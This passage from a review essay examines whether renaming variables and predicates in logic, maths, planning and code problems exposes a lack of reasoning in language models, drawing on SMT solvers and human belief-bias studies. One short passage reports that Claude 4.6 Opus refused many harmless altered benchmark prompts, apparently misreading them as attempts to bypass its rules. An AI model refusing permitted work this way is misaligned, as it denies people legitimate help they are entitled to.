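| GPT-5.2 | 29.5% | 34.5% | 32.0% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 35.5% | 34.5% | 35.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 35.25% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 34.5% | 38.5% | 36.5% | 21.9% |
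| Average | 32.1% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 16.3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models may depend on the words in a problem more than on its logical structure, but their method changes more than the names. One original premise is that unsupervised learning algorithms do not require labelled data. In the renamed version, any x with property "Pre6" does not bear relation "Pre3" to "labeledData". This strips the predicates of their meaning, but it also replaces ordinary English with a formula written out in words. Reordering the premises leaves each sentence unchanged, so the gap between 33 and 16 per cent could come from the new names, the new style or both.

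Other results from the same experiment suggest that the style matters more than the lost meaning. Rewriting negations without changing any names altered 32.3 per cent of verdicts, and rewriting the conclusion, for example by adding "or five times five equals one", altered 33.8 per cent. Renaming altered about as many. If lost meaning were the main cause, new predicates should do much more damage than new constants, since a reader learns more from "requires labelled data" than from "Tom". The difference is only two points on average, and for o4-mini new constants did more damage.

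Zhou and colleagues illustrate a renaming failure with an example in which the tested model answered the renamed problem correctly. The original problem concerns a text summarisation model "trained with machine learning algorithms", and asks whether supervised learning was used to train it. The tested model answered True to the original and Unknown to the renamed version. The renamed premises cover only what is true of any algorithm used to train the summarisation model. They don't establish that such an algorithm exists, which the conclusion requires. If there were none, every premise would be true and the conclusion would be false, so Unknown is the right answer, and the tested model gave this reason. The mistake is in the formula, which left out the existence of a training algorithm that the English implied.

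The audit of 360 violations found five false alarms, but it could not have caught this mistake because it checked the changed problems against their formulas and did not check the formulas against the original English. The true rate of false alarms could therefore be much higher.

Zhou and colleagues also did not measure how often a model changes its verdict when given the same problem twice, but they found that repeating one premise, which adds no information, changed 15.9 per cent of verdicts. If rerunning an identical prompt changes no more verdicts than that, variation between runs accounts for at most about half of the 33 per cent.

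Over all twenty kinds of change, adding worked examples to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-5.2's violation rate from 26.8 to 18.6 per cent and DeepSeek Reasoner's from 29.4 to 20.5 per cent, but made almost no difference to o4-mini's. Some models may have learned from the examples when the benchmark treats "Unknown" as correct, which would reduce violations without making the models less dependent on names.

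### Logic problems with letters for names

Two other studies avoid the translation problem because their puzzles never had meaningful names. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can find a rule that explains a set of examples. Each problem describes several small worlds containing objects, two properties called P and Q, and two relations called R and S. Some objects in each world are labeled. The model must write one logical formula that accounts for the labels in all the worlds, and a program checks the formula exactly.

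In a pilot with 30 of these problems, Batzoglou renamed P, Q, R and S as Foo, Bar, Blorp and Wump, and gave the objects new names such as dax₁. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent, while Gemini 3's fell from 40.0 to 33.3 per cent. Each change is a net difference of two problems, which could easily be chance. Batzoglou notes that the pilot doesn't establish invariance, although performance did not collapse. A sample this small could miss a real fall of ten points. The pilot also replaced one set of meaningless labels with another, so it cannot show what happens when a model loses meaningful names.

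Işık and Li tested GPT-5.2 on much larger sets of formulas. Its accuracy on the propositional ones was almost perfect, so names can have caused few errors there. The letters in these formulas have no fixed roles, so if particular letters often caused errors, some should have appeared in the test.

Işık and Li also used linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. A formula might require that p stay true until q becomes true, and the model has to write a sequence of states that satisfies it. GPT-5.2 was right 86.83 per cent of the time. Its alpha-covariance on formulas with five letters was 77.56 per cent, equivalent to about 28 different answers over the 120 renamings of a formula. It gave about 119 on the propositional formulas, where it was more accurate, so a model can be more consistent on the task it does worse at.

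### Competition mathematics

In mathematics, a tester can rename the variables without changing the rest of the sentence. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for 1,051 problems from the 1938 to 2024 Putnam Competitions, a hard American contest for university students. OpenAI's o3 proposed new names, and a program rejected any that clashed with names already in the problem. Constants such as π were left unchanged.

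Each problem has four renamed versions. For example, one problem asks about the volume V of a buoy with radius r, and its renamed versions replace V with the descriptive name "volume", an unrelated noun, a misleading name or a string of random letters. A fifth version changes the mathematical problem itself and its answer, but keeps the method of proof.

Eighteen models attempted every version once. The table shows the models' average drop in accuracy and the share of problems they solved in the original version but failed in the new one.

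| Version | New name for V | Average fall in accuracy | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | 0.8 points | 30.0% |
| Unrelated nouns | calendar | 2.7 points | 33.6% |
| Misleading | surfacearea | 2.9 points | 35.7% |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza | 3.2 points | 35.7% |
| Changed problem, same method | – | 10.0 points | 57.3% |

Misleading names lowered accuracy no more than random strings of letters did. Models seem mostly to have relied on the definitions of the variables in the problem, though calling a volume "surfacearea" could in principle lead a model to use the wrong formula. The length of the random strings can't explain most of the loss, because accuracy was only half a point lower with them than with the unrelated nouns.

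The two numerical columns give very different impressions of how much names matter because the models gained solutions as well as losing them. On average, they solved about 28 per cent of the original problems. When symbols such as V became words such as "volume", they failed 30 per cent of the problems they had solved before, or about 8.5 per cent of all problems. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so they must also have newly solved about 7.7 per cent of all problems. With random letters, they lost about 10 per cent and gained about 7 per cent.

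The outcome changed on roughly 16 per cent of problems with descriptive names and 17 per cent with random letters. Most of these changes are probably ordinary variation between attempts, but Hao and colleagues did not rerun the original problems to measure that variation for the renamed versions. They ran repeated trials only for the changed problems, using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The difference in accuracy between descriptive names and random letters, about 2.4 points, is a better estimate of the effect of names.

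Language models graded the answers, and 803 of the 1,051 problems ask for proofs. A grader might find a proof full of random letters harder to follow and mark it down. The 248 calculation problems give some reassurance, because Hao and colleagues also graded them by matching the final answer exactly, and the two methods disagreed on less than 1 per cent of them. On these problems too, models lost more of the problems they had solved under the original names when the new names were random letters (25.6 per cent) than when they were descriptive (21.3 per cent).

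### Why do models fail the renamed versions?

Hao and colleagues tried to find out why models fail renamed versions of problems they have solved. They gave four models the renamed problem again, sometimes adding the opening of a correct solution up to its first equation. In 90 cases, a model succeeded with the opening of an expert's solution but failed without it, while the reverse happened in 28. An opening from the model's own earlier solution, with the new names filled in, made no significant difference.

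If the new names had only confused the model about which symbol stood for what, its own opening should have helped. The expert's opening often supplied something else, such as the form of the answer. This suggests that many of the failures came from not finding the key idea, which could happen on any second attempt. The evidence is limited, because a model's own opening may stop before reaching anything useful, and more than half of the failures remained even with the expert's opening.

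Hao and colleagues interpret the failures as inconsistency. When a model failed a renamed problem, its solution shared fewer words and symbols with its solution to the original problem than when it succeeded. This held for all 18 models and all four kinds of name. But even without renaming, a failed attempt would normally resemble a correct solution less than another correct solution would. Comparing two attempts at the same problem, with no names changed, would show how much of the difference is due to renaming.

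Results on the fifth version support the main claim that changing the mathematics hurts models more than changing the names. The size of the gap is less certain, because another model rated 487 of the changed problems harder than the originals. On the 537 it rated equally hard, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for the worst kind of renaming on the same problems.

### Names and numbers in easier problems

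An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024 by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned primary-school word problems into templates to vary the people's names and the numbers separately. Names mattered less here too, as the models of that time were more sensitive to new numbers. New numbers change the calculation as well as the text, so that result concerns arithmetic at least as much as memory.

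Even easy problems can show that a weak model depends on names. Hao and colleagues used their method to test six models on 159 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. The score of GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, fell by 21.4 points when random letters replaced the variables. On ALG514, a set of simple algebra word problems, they tested one model, whose score fell from 93.6 per cent to 90.9 with unrelated nouns and 89.3 with random letters.

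A harsher kind of substitution replaces ordinary words and tells the model how to undo the change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and two of them resemble renaming. "Wrappers" turns a word such as "number" into "2(number)". "Opposites" replaces "least" with "most" and explains in the prompt that "most" now means "least". Words like these normally belong to C, the set of fixed names, because the problem depends on their meaning. The explanation makes it fair to change them, but the model then has to translate them back before it can solve the problem.

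According to Golikov and colleagues, all eight models handled this type of substitution relatively well. The large losses came mostly from reversed text and text arranged in grids. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent on average across all 13 changes, so these figures are weak evidence about renaming in particular.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules. Strange strings in a renaming test could also trigger refusals, and counting these as wrong answers would overstate how much the model's reasoning depends on names.

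### Names in computer programs

Code seems well suited to renaming tests because a computer ignores what a programmer calls a variable. This Python function calculates an average:

`def mean(values): return sum(values) / len(values)`

We can replace "values" with "x" and "mean" with "f" throughout a program without changing its results. But "sum" and "len" are built-in functions that add up a list and count its members, so they belong to C unless the program redefines them.

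*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) tested whether models could correctly continue Python code that began by swapping two built-in functions. For example, if the first line swaps `sum` and `len`, the correct way to calculate an average is `len(values) / sum(values)`. Models preferred the usual `sum(values) / len(values)`, which was now wrong, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones. The models in that study are now several generations old, and most could only continue a text without reasoning about it first.

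Later experiments removed meaningful names instead of swapping them. In 2025, Le and colleagues found that without these names, models were worse at summarising a program's purpose and predicting its output. A name like "calculate_tax" is legitimate evidence of a program's purpose, and a human reader would also find summarising harder without it. But the output depends only on the instructions, so a model that predicts it less accurately when the names are removed has been relying on names that should not matter.

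Işık and Li cite a 2026 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which performance on coding tasks fell by up to 70 per cent after changes that preserved the programs' behaviour. Renaming variables was only one of several such changes, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall renaming alone would cause.

Işık and Li conclude from such results that training on renamed examples and better prompting cannot remove the dependence on names, and that only a different network design can. Guaranteeing invariance under every possible renaming may well require a special design, but results for current models in mathematics and planning show that the average loss in performance can be small without one.

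### Why the results differ

All three logic studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain why the results differ. GPT-5.2 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts on the English problems, solved slightly more of Batzoglou's puzzles after renaming, and made almost no mistakes on propositional formulas. Renaming the English problems removed meaning and also rewrote the sentences, whereas the puzzles and formulas had arbitrary names from the start and otherwise kept their form.

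The number of meaningful words left in a problem probably also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4 per cent of the original Putnam problems and 72.9 per cent of the versions with random letters, keeping 93 per cent of its score. It kept 88 per cent of its score on planning problems when random strings replaced every action, predicate and object. A renamed Putnam problem still contains words such as "cone" and "prime", which indicate the kind of mathematics needed. Putnam and planning problems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

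Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Zhou and colleagues count every changed verdict, including changes from wrong to right, and report that 33 per cent changed. On the Putnam problems, accuracy fell by about 3 points, but the models also failed 36 per cent of the problems they had solved before the renaming. Neither study subtracts ordinary variation between runs. This variation inflates the 33 and 36 per cent figures but mostly cancels out in the loss of accuracy.

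Newer models are not steadily better at handling renamed problems. When random letters replaced the original names in the Putnam problems, GPT-4o kept 72 per cent of its score, while GPT-4.1 and o3 each kept 91 per cent. Claude Opus 4, which is newer than GPT-4.1, kept only 81 per cent. Hao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, on a sample of the problems. Of the 85 with usable results for both versions, it solved 50 with the original names and 40 with random letters. The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.021), but not after correction for the four kinds of name they tested. It is still a reason not to assume that renaming no longer affects newer models.

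The effect of misleading names depends on how firmly the old meaning is established. On the Putnam problems, misleading names hurt performance no more than random letters did, and in planning, names that a model invented to be deceptive did not reliably hurt more than random words. Swapping the names of Python functions did mislead models. A problem can define a variable called "surfacearea" to mean anything, and models' training data includes many problems that define their own variables. In that data, "len" counts the members of a list in a vast number of programs and almost never does anything else.

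## Does failing a renaming test show that a model did not reason?

Suppose a model solves a problem but fails it when the names are changed, and does this too often for ordinary variation between runs to explain. Critics of language models infer that the model was not reasoning, because its answers depended on names that are irrelevant to valid reasoning. Jiang and colleagues state this conclusion in the subtitle of their paper on the Linda problem, "Large Language Models Are Not Yet Genuine Reasoners". Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, suggest that models which solve complex problems but fail simpler variants reach their answers through mechanisms fundamentally unlike human reasoning.

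The first premise is ambiguous. Names do not affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they may affect whether a particular reasoner finds the proof. We can test the inference on theorem-proving programs and on people, since hardly anyone doubts that both can reason.

### Theorem provers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. Engineers use them to prove software correct. A verification tool writes a formula stating that the software can violate its specification, and if the solver shows that this formula can't be true, the software meets the specification. Solvers are sound, meaning that, apart from bugs, they report a proof only where one exists.

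Names still affect whether a solver finds the proof in time. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) tested the solver Z3 on 17,043 formulas from six verification projects. Z3 had a minute for each of 180 versions of every formula: 60 with the symbols renamed, 60 with the statements reordered and 60 with different random seeds. The paper called a formula unstable if, roughly, Z3 solved between 5 and 95 per cent of its versions. With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6 per cent of the formulas were unstable. The figure reached 5.0 per cent in one project, a version of the security program Komodo.

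Reordering caused more instability than renaming. Of the 103 unstable formulas in that Komodo project, 36.9 per cent were unstable only under reordering, 6.8 per cent only under renaming and 3.9 per cent only under new seeds. Renaming therefore destabilised at least 7 and at most 61 of the project's 2,054 formulas, or no more than 3 per cent.

The cause is how a solver searches. It sets some part of the formula to true, derives the consequences, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. Fifty yes-or-no choices have about a thousand trillion combinations, so the solver needs rules of thumb for what to try first. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that these rules typically break ties by the order in which symbols and statements appear. If a tool declares symbols alphabetically, renaming "total" as "amount" moves it up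 the list, and the solver may start with a different choice. That may change the time it takes to reach a contradiction from seconds to hours.

A small edit to Z3 had a similar effect. Between two versions of the solver, 285 of the formulas in *Mariposa* went from stable to unstable. *Mariposa* traces 115 of these to a single edit that added eight lines of code and removed two. The edit changed the order in which Z3 sorts alternatives joined by "or", but not the meaning of the formulas.

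This dependence on names can be partly removed. Amrollahi and colleagues rewrite each formula into a standard form, naming symbols and sorting statements according to their structure. A perfect standard form would remove the instability, but finding one is as hard as working out whether two graphs are renamed copies of each other, so they use an approximation. On 1,570 formulas about equality, the total time for another solver, cvc5, typically varied by 286 seconds between scrambled versions of the set. The standard form cut this variation to 4 seconds. Both figures are small compared with the total of about 102,000 seconds, which includes a penalty for each unsolved formula, so an average can look steady while individual formulas go from solved to unsolved.

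Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the instability to facts in the formula that the proof doesn't need (*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, 2024). Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from engineering faults that developers could fix (*A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*). If so, fixing those faults could let a solver pass many more renaming tests without changing its logic.

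A solver with a time limit thus violates the renaming equation even though every step it takes is a valid inference. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because a solver that fails returns no answer, while a model often returns a wrong one. The comparison is closest when a model runs out of tokens, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did on the obfuscated planning tasks.

### People

Psychologists have studied how content affects human reasoning since at least the 1920s. The most famous test is Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a card with D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3.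 Five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave a puzzle of this kind got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

People do better when the content is familiar. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among the four most common selections, the correct one accounted for 19 per cent with abstract rules, 29 per cent with everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and 64 per cent with social rules, such as one that beer drinkers must be over 19. The last figure exaggerates the effect of content, because social rules also change the task from finding out whether a rule is true to finding out who might be breaking it. The rise from 19 to 29 per cent is closer to the effect of a renaming.

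Belief bias in syllogisms gives a cleaner comparison. From "no cigarettes are cheap" and "some addictive things are cheap", it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument, but few people believe its conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students such arguments in short prose passages and told them to assume the passages were true. The table shows how many accepted each kind of argument.

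| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

Each student judged one argument of each kind, on different topics. At least 11 of the 24 must therefore have accepted the valid argument with a believable conclusion and rejected the valid one with an unbelievable conclusion. At least 20 must have done the same with the invalid arguments. The critics' inference would imply that most of these students were not reasoning.

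A critic could accept that and argue that people often judge a conclusion without reasoning about it. The students' spoken explanations partly support this, since some read like excuses for a decision already made. In other explanations, students worked from the premises to the conclusion, and belief bias was smaller but still present. Students also accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid, so their answers depended on structure as well as content.

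Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five language models of the time. They wrote new problems, so that no model could have seen them in training, and tested two groups of 625 and 360 people. On syllogisms, people and all five models did better when the conclusion's believability matched its validity. The published statistics imply that Google's Flan-PaLM 2 was right 92 per cent of the time when the two matched and 50 per cent when they conflicted, and that PaLM 2-M was right 85 and 27 per cent of the time.

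In Lampinen and colleagues' version of the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. People who took more than 80 seconds were right about 38 per cent of the time on a typical realistic rule, but only about 16 per cent of the time on an arbitrary one. Even mathematics students and professional mathematicians scored below 50 per cent on the abstract task in an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, but their scores don't show that they cannot reason.

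Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models. Many newer models are much less sensitive to content. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 per cent on syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and 98.6 per cent where they conflicted. Qwen3-Next 80B dropped much more, from 86.3 to 58.3 per cent, even though it reasons at length before answering.

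A system can contain a procedure that ignores content and still fail a renaming test. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who traced which parts of a network are used in judging syllogisms. They found mechanisms that do not depend on content, but these were entangled with the model's knowledge of the world, which could distort the result.

### Four explanations of a failure

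A model that fails after a renaming may have recalled the original answer because it recognised the names. It may have reasoned both times, but used the original names to decide what to try first. It may have had trouble reading strange strings and keeping them apart. Or the new names may have had associations that misled it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the failure.

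| Explanation | New problem with the usual names | Old problem with short, neutral words | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by name | Fails | Fails | Repeats the old answer after a change to the problem |
| Names guided the search | Succeeds | Fails | Recovers with enough extra time |
| Strings costly to track | Succeeds | Succeeds | Miscopies or confuses names |
| Misleading associations | Succeeds | Succeeds | Errors fit the names' usual meanings |

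One way to test for recall is to keep the names and change the problem so that its answer changes too. A model that has memorised a plan for three blocks will repeat it after the blocks have moved. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the name "Linda" seems to have triggered models' recall of a famous puzzle. Of 500 problems, GPT-4-turbo solved 110 only when the worked example used "Linda" and 13 only when the name was changed. When the model worked step by step, the figures were 109 and 12, so the extra reasoning left the net loss from changing the name at 97 problems. Results for other models were mixed. GPT-3.5's net loss, for example, fell from 146 problems to 106 when it worked step by step.

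If the names only guided the search, more time or more attempts should help. The model should also be able to check a finished solution equally well under either set of names, since checking needs little search. But a little extra time may not be enough. Raising Z3's limit from 60 to 150 seconds left the share of unstable formulas about the same in the two projects tested.

A glossary, such as "'wug' means 'pick up'", restores the hints that the original names gave. In one planning experiment, o4-mini did much better after researchers replaced strange names with sensible words that the model had proposed. But a model that relies on recall could also use a glossary to translate the problem back and recall the old answer. Researchers therefore need to pair the glossary with new problems, which the model can't have memorised.

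Short, familiar words with no connection to the task remove most of the reading difficulty without restoring any hints. Testers can also control length directly. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) examined why models handled some facts about people better when the name came before the description. To check whether the shorter length of names was responsible, the researchers invented names as long as the descriptions, averaging about 20 tokens, and the difference remained. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model only to match cards to the parts of a Wason rule. It did this about equally well for realistic, arbitrary and nonsense rules, so trouble with the parts could not explain its trouble with the whole task.

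A test for misleading associations has to compare names that mislead with names that are merely unrelated. Lampinen and colleagues made odd rules by shuffling the parts of realistic ones, such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". They also made rules that contradict common sense, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, with "parachute" still among the cards. Models generally scored close to chance on the contradictory rules but well above chance on the shuffled ones, so conflict with what they knew did more harm than oddity alone. In the Putnam problems, however, misleading variable names hurt performance no more than random letters did.

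### Large losses on easy problems

Critics have a good reply to the view that new names lower a model's score only by making a search longer or a text harder to read. If so, renaming should do little harm on easy problems, where there is time to spare.

SMT solvers also tend to be less stable on harder formulas. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 versions of formulas, with a limit of 20 minutes. They standardised the names and changed only the order of the statements, so their results concern the search, not renaming. None of the formulas was unstable in a set that Z3 solved in about a second on average, but 29 per cent were unstable in a set chosen for difficulty, where the average was 751 seconds. Among formulas that a solver finished in every version, solving time also varied more, relative to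 its average, for the harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern, in that content had no significant effect on accuracy in their easiest task, for people or for models.

Some failures of language models don't fit this pattern. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 82.0 per cent on syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and 35.2 per cent where they conflicted. A syllogism has two premises and needs no long search. The second score is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model was probably judging whether the conclusions were believable. In a case like this, a large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model did not reason its way to those answers.

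The reply works only if the problems are easy for the model, and a high score on the originals doesn't show that, because the model may have memorised them. Its score on new problems with short, neutral names is a better measure. Short problems can also be harder than they look. The students in 1983 accepted 92 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and many probably didn't reason their way to those verdicts, but they could still reason. To show that a model can't reason at all, critics would need it to fail new problems of several kinds, with neutral names and ample time.

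## Does passing a renaming test show that a model reasoned?

A model that fails a renaming test may still be able to reason. Some people also infer from a pass that a model reasoned. Golikov and colleagues call invariance to surface changes "a critical attribute of robust reasoning", and *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a fundamental requirement for trustworthy reasoning agents. Both treat invariance as necessary. A stronger view holds that it is also sufficient, because reasoning consists of giving answers that stay the same, or change to match the new names, under every transformation that preserves the logic of a problem.

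### Reasoning defined as invariance

Højer gives this view an exact form, although he himself concludes that language models perform statistical inference and don't reason. His definition has two conditions. The first, transformation invariance, is the approximate invariance that he measures by total variation distance, required here under every change to a text that preserves its logic. The second, inferential invariance, concerns rules such as modus ponens, which leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Whenever a conclusion y follows from a text x by the rule, the model must satisfy

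κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ,

where κ(y | x) is the probability that the model continues x with y, and δ is small. This must remain true after any of the permitted changes to x.

Despite its name, inferential invariance is a requirement that answers be correct. It also needs a small repair, since it makes sense only if the text ends by asking about one particular conclusion. Without such a question, if a text contains P, R, "if P then Q" and "if R then S", then Q and S both follow by modus ponens, but they can't both have a probability above one half as the next statement.

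A renaming test measures only the first condition, and only for one kind of change. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, discusses a similar gap in the theory of truth. He argues that we should judge a statement by its invariance across relevant changes of environment, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. Like Tarski's criterion, this leaves open which transformations to choose. Testing more transformations would not be enough to show reasoning, because a policy that always gives the same verdict is invariant under every transformation that preserves the correct verdict.

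### Always the same answer

Renaming never changes the answer of a policy that says "Unknown" to every logic problem, so its violation rate is zero, lower than that of any model Zhou and colleagues tested. Højer's second condition excludes this policy, and so does checking its answers against an answer key.

A model that favours one answer has the same advantage to a lesser degree. If it says yes 90 per cent of the time whatever the question, its answers to two versions of a problem will match 82 per cent of the time by chance. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the rest, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On one set of ordering puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3 per cent of pairs, but its corrected score, averaged over puzzles of all sizes, was 0.00.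 *FormInv* (2026), a test built on mathematical theorems, adds balanced sets of true and false statements, because a model biased towards "true" could otherwise score well.

Jiang and Zhai also separate pairs where both answers are right from pairs where both are wrong. In one experiment, they gave models a list of rules about invented words and asked whether a certain conclusion followed, with yes and no equally often correct. Each rule appeared once as "If a and b, then c" and once as "c holds whenever a and b hold". GPT-4.1 produced these results:

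| Number of rules | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 64 | 44.5% | 44.0% | 11.5% |

The two answers agreed on 91.5 per cent of pairs with four rules and on 88.5 per cent with 64. Over the same range, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. These pairs differed in wording rather than names, but the violation rate for renamings could also stay low while accuracy fell to chance.

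A model can also become more accurate while its violation rate stays almost the same. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning to a plain prompt, DeepSeek Reasoner's violation rate barely changed, from 20.7 to 20.5 per cent, but the share of pairs with two right answers rose from 49.9 to 69.8 per cent, and the share with two wrong answers fell from 29.4 to 9.8 per cent.

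### Counting the premises

A policy can also vary its answers sensibly and still ignore how the facts are connected. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies simple problems with facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The task is to decide whether the facts and rules prove a further statement about Alice. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In one of the paper's samples, the answer was usually yes when a problem had more than 40 rules. A policy that only counts rules therefore does better than guessing, and it passes a renaming test because renaming doesn't change the number of rules.

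Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on two samples of these problems. They made one sample by generating rules first and then working out the answers, and the other by choosing answers first and then writing rules to fit. Either method can produce every possible problem. On new problems that needed two steps of reasoning, the model trained on the answers-first sample scored 99.9 per cent when the problems were answers-first and 53.0 per cent when they were rules-first.

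A renaming test would have missed this. The adjectives in these problems have no meaning and are chosen at random from a list of 150, so shuffling them produces problems of the same kind, and the model would also get about 99.9 per cent of those right. Its answers to an original and its renamed copy could therefore differ in at most about 0.2 per cent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the same network could solve every problem when they set its parameters by hand so that each layer carried out one step of the proof. The trained version had instead picked up statistical features of its sample, such as a link between the number of rules and the answer. The researchers could remove this link from most of the data, but they argue that there are countless such features and that removing all of them together is infeasible.

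### Sixteen stored answers

Counting rules often gives the wrong answer, but a lookup table can be right every time. A map of three towns has six possible one-way roads from one town to another. Each road is either present or absent, which makes 2⁶ = 64 maps. Many of these are renamed copies of one another, and only 16 differ in structure, according to *Number of unlabeled simple digraphs with n nodes*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

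A policy can exploit this by first converting each map to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all its renamed copies. For example, it can number the towns 1, 2 and 3 in all six possible ways. For each numbering, it writes a 1 for each road that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, taking the roads in the order 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 2→3, 3→1, 3→2. It then keeps the smallest of the six results.

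In the road problem, Arden and Bray have roads to each other and to Corley. The result is 111100 if Corley is town 3, 110011 if it is town 2, and 001111 if it is town 1. The smallest is 001111, so the policy looks up that row of its table. The stored answer for which town has no road out is "town 1", which the policy translates back to Corley. If we rename Corley as Dunmore, the policy reaches the same row and answers "Dunmore".

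The stored answers have to respect each map's automorphisms. Two numberings produce 001111, one with Arden as town 2 and one with Bray as town 2. If the row contained "town 2" alone, the answer would depend on which numbering the program tried first. The row must therefore contain both town 2 and town 3 or neither, as the lemma about the four-arrow graph requires. Automorphisms also determine how many of the 64 maps share a row. Mathar notes in *OEIS A367500* that the number of labelled versions of a graph with n nodes is n! divided by its number of automorphisms, which here is 6/2 = 3.

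With 16 correct rows, the policy passes every renaming test on three towns and never makes a mistake. But it has no answers for the 4,096 maps of four towns, which fall into 218 classes. If we added a row for each class and filled it in at random, respecting automorphisms, the policy would pass every renaming test on four towns too.

Lopez-Paz describes a similar case in arithmetic. A network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly may fail on four-digit ones, and he thinks it has probably memorised a table of sums, of which there are only 8 × 8 = 64. Language models are more flexible than a table, but they can also recognise a familiar problem without its usual names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it identified Sokoban from the rules alone.

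### Within an orbit and between orbits

The renaming equation only connects problems in the same orbit. If the task itself treats names as interchangeable, a renaming-invariant policy that is right on one version of a problem is right on every version. But the equation still holds if we replace the policy's answers on one whole orbit with any others that respect the automorphisms, so renaming-invariance doesn't guarantee any generalisation between orbits.

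For a yes-or-no question about three towns, the equation reduces the number of possible policies from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. But a policy that is right on all three-town maps can be extended to four towns in 2²¹⁸ renaming-invariant ways, and only one of them is right on every four-town map.

This may seem to conflict with a common belief in machine learning, that models generalise better when their design includes the symmetries of the task. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved a version of that belief. They compare a predictor f with its average f̄, which we get by running f on every transformed version of an input, undoing the transformation in each output, and taking the mean. If f* gives the true answers, the expected squared error of f is

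noise + ‖f* − f̄‖² + ‖f − f̄‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the average squared size of a difference. Averaging removes the last term exactly and leaves the others alone.

Suppose a problem has three renamed versions, the true answer to each is 1, and a model outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean squared error is 0.22. Replacing each output with their average, 0.6, reduces the error to 0.16. The reduction of 0.06 comes from removing the disagreement among the three outputs, and the remaining 0.16 is the error in the model's average answer.

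Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate the expected gain for a linear model fitted by least squares. If the order of its d inputs doesn't matter and it has n training examples, with n greater than d + 1, the gain is

σ²(d − 1)/(n − d − 1),

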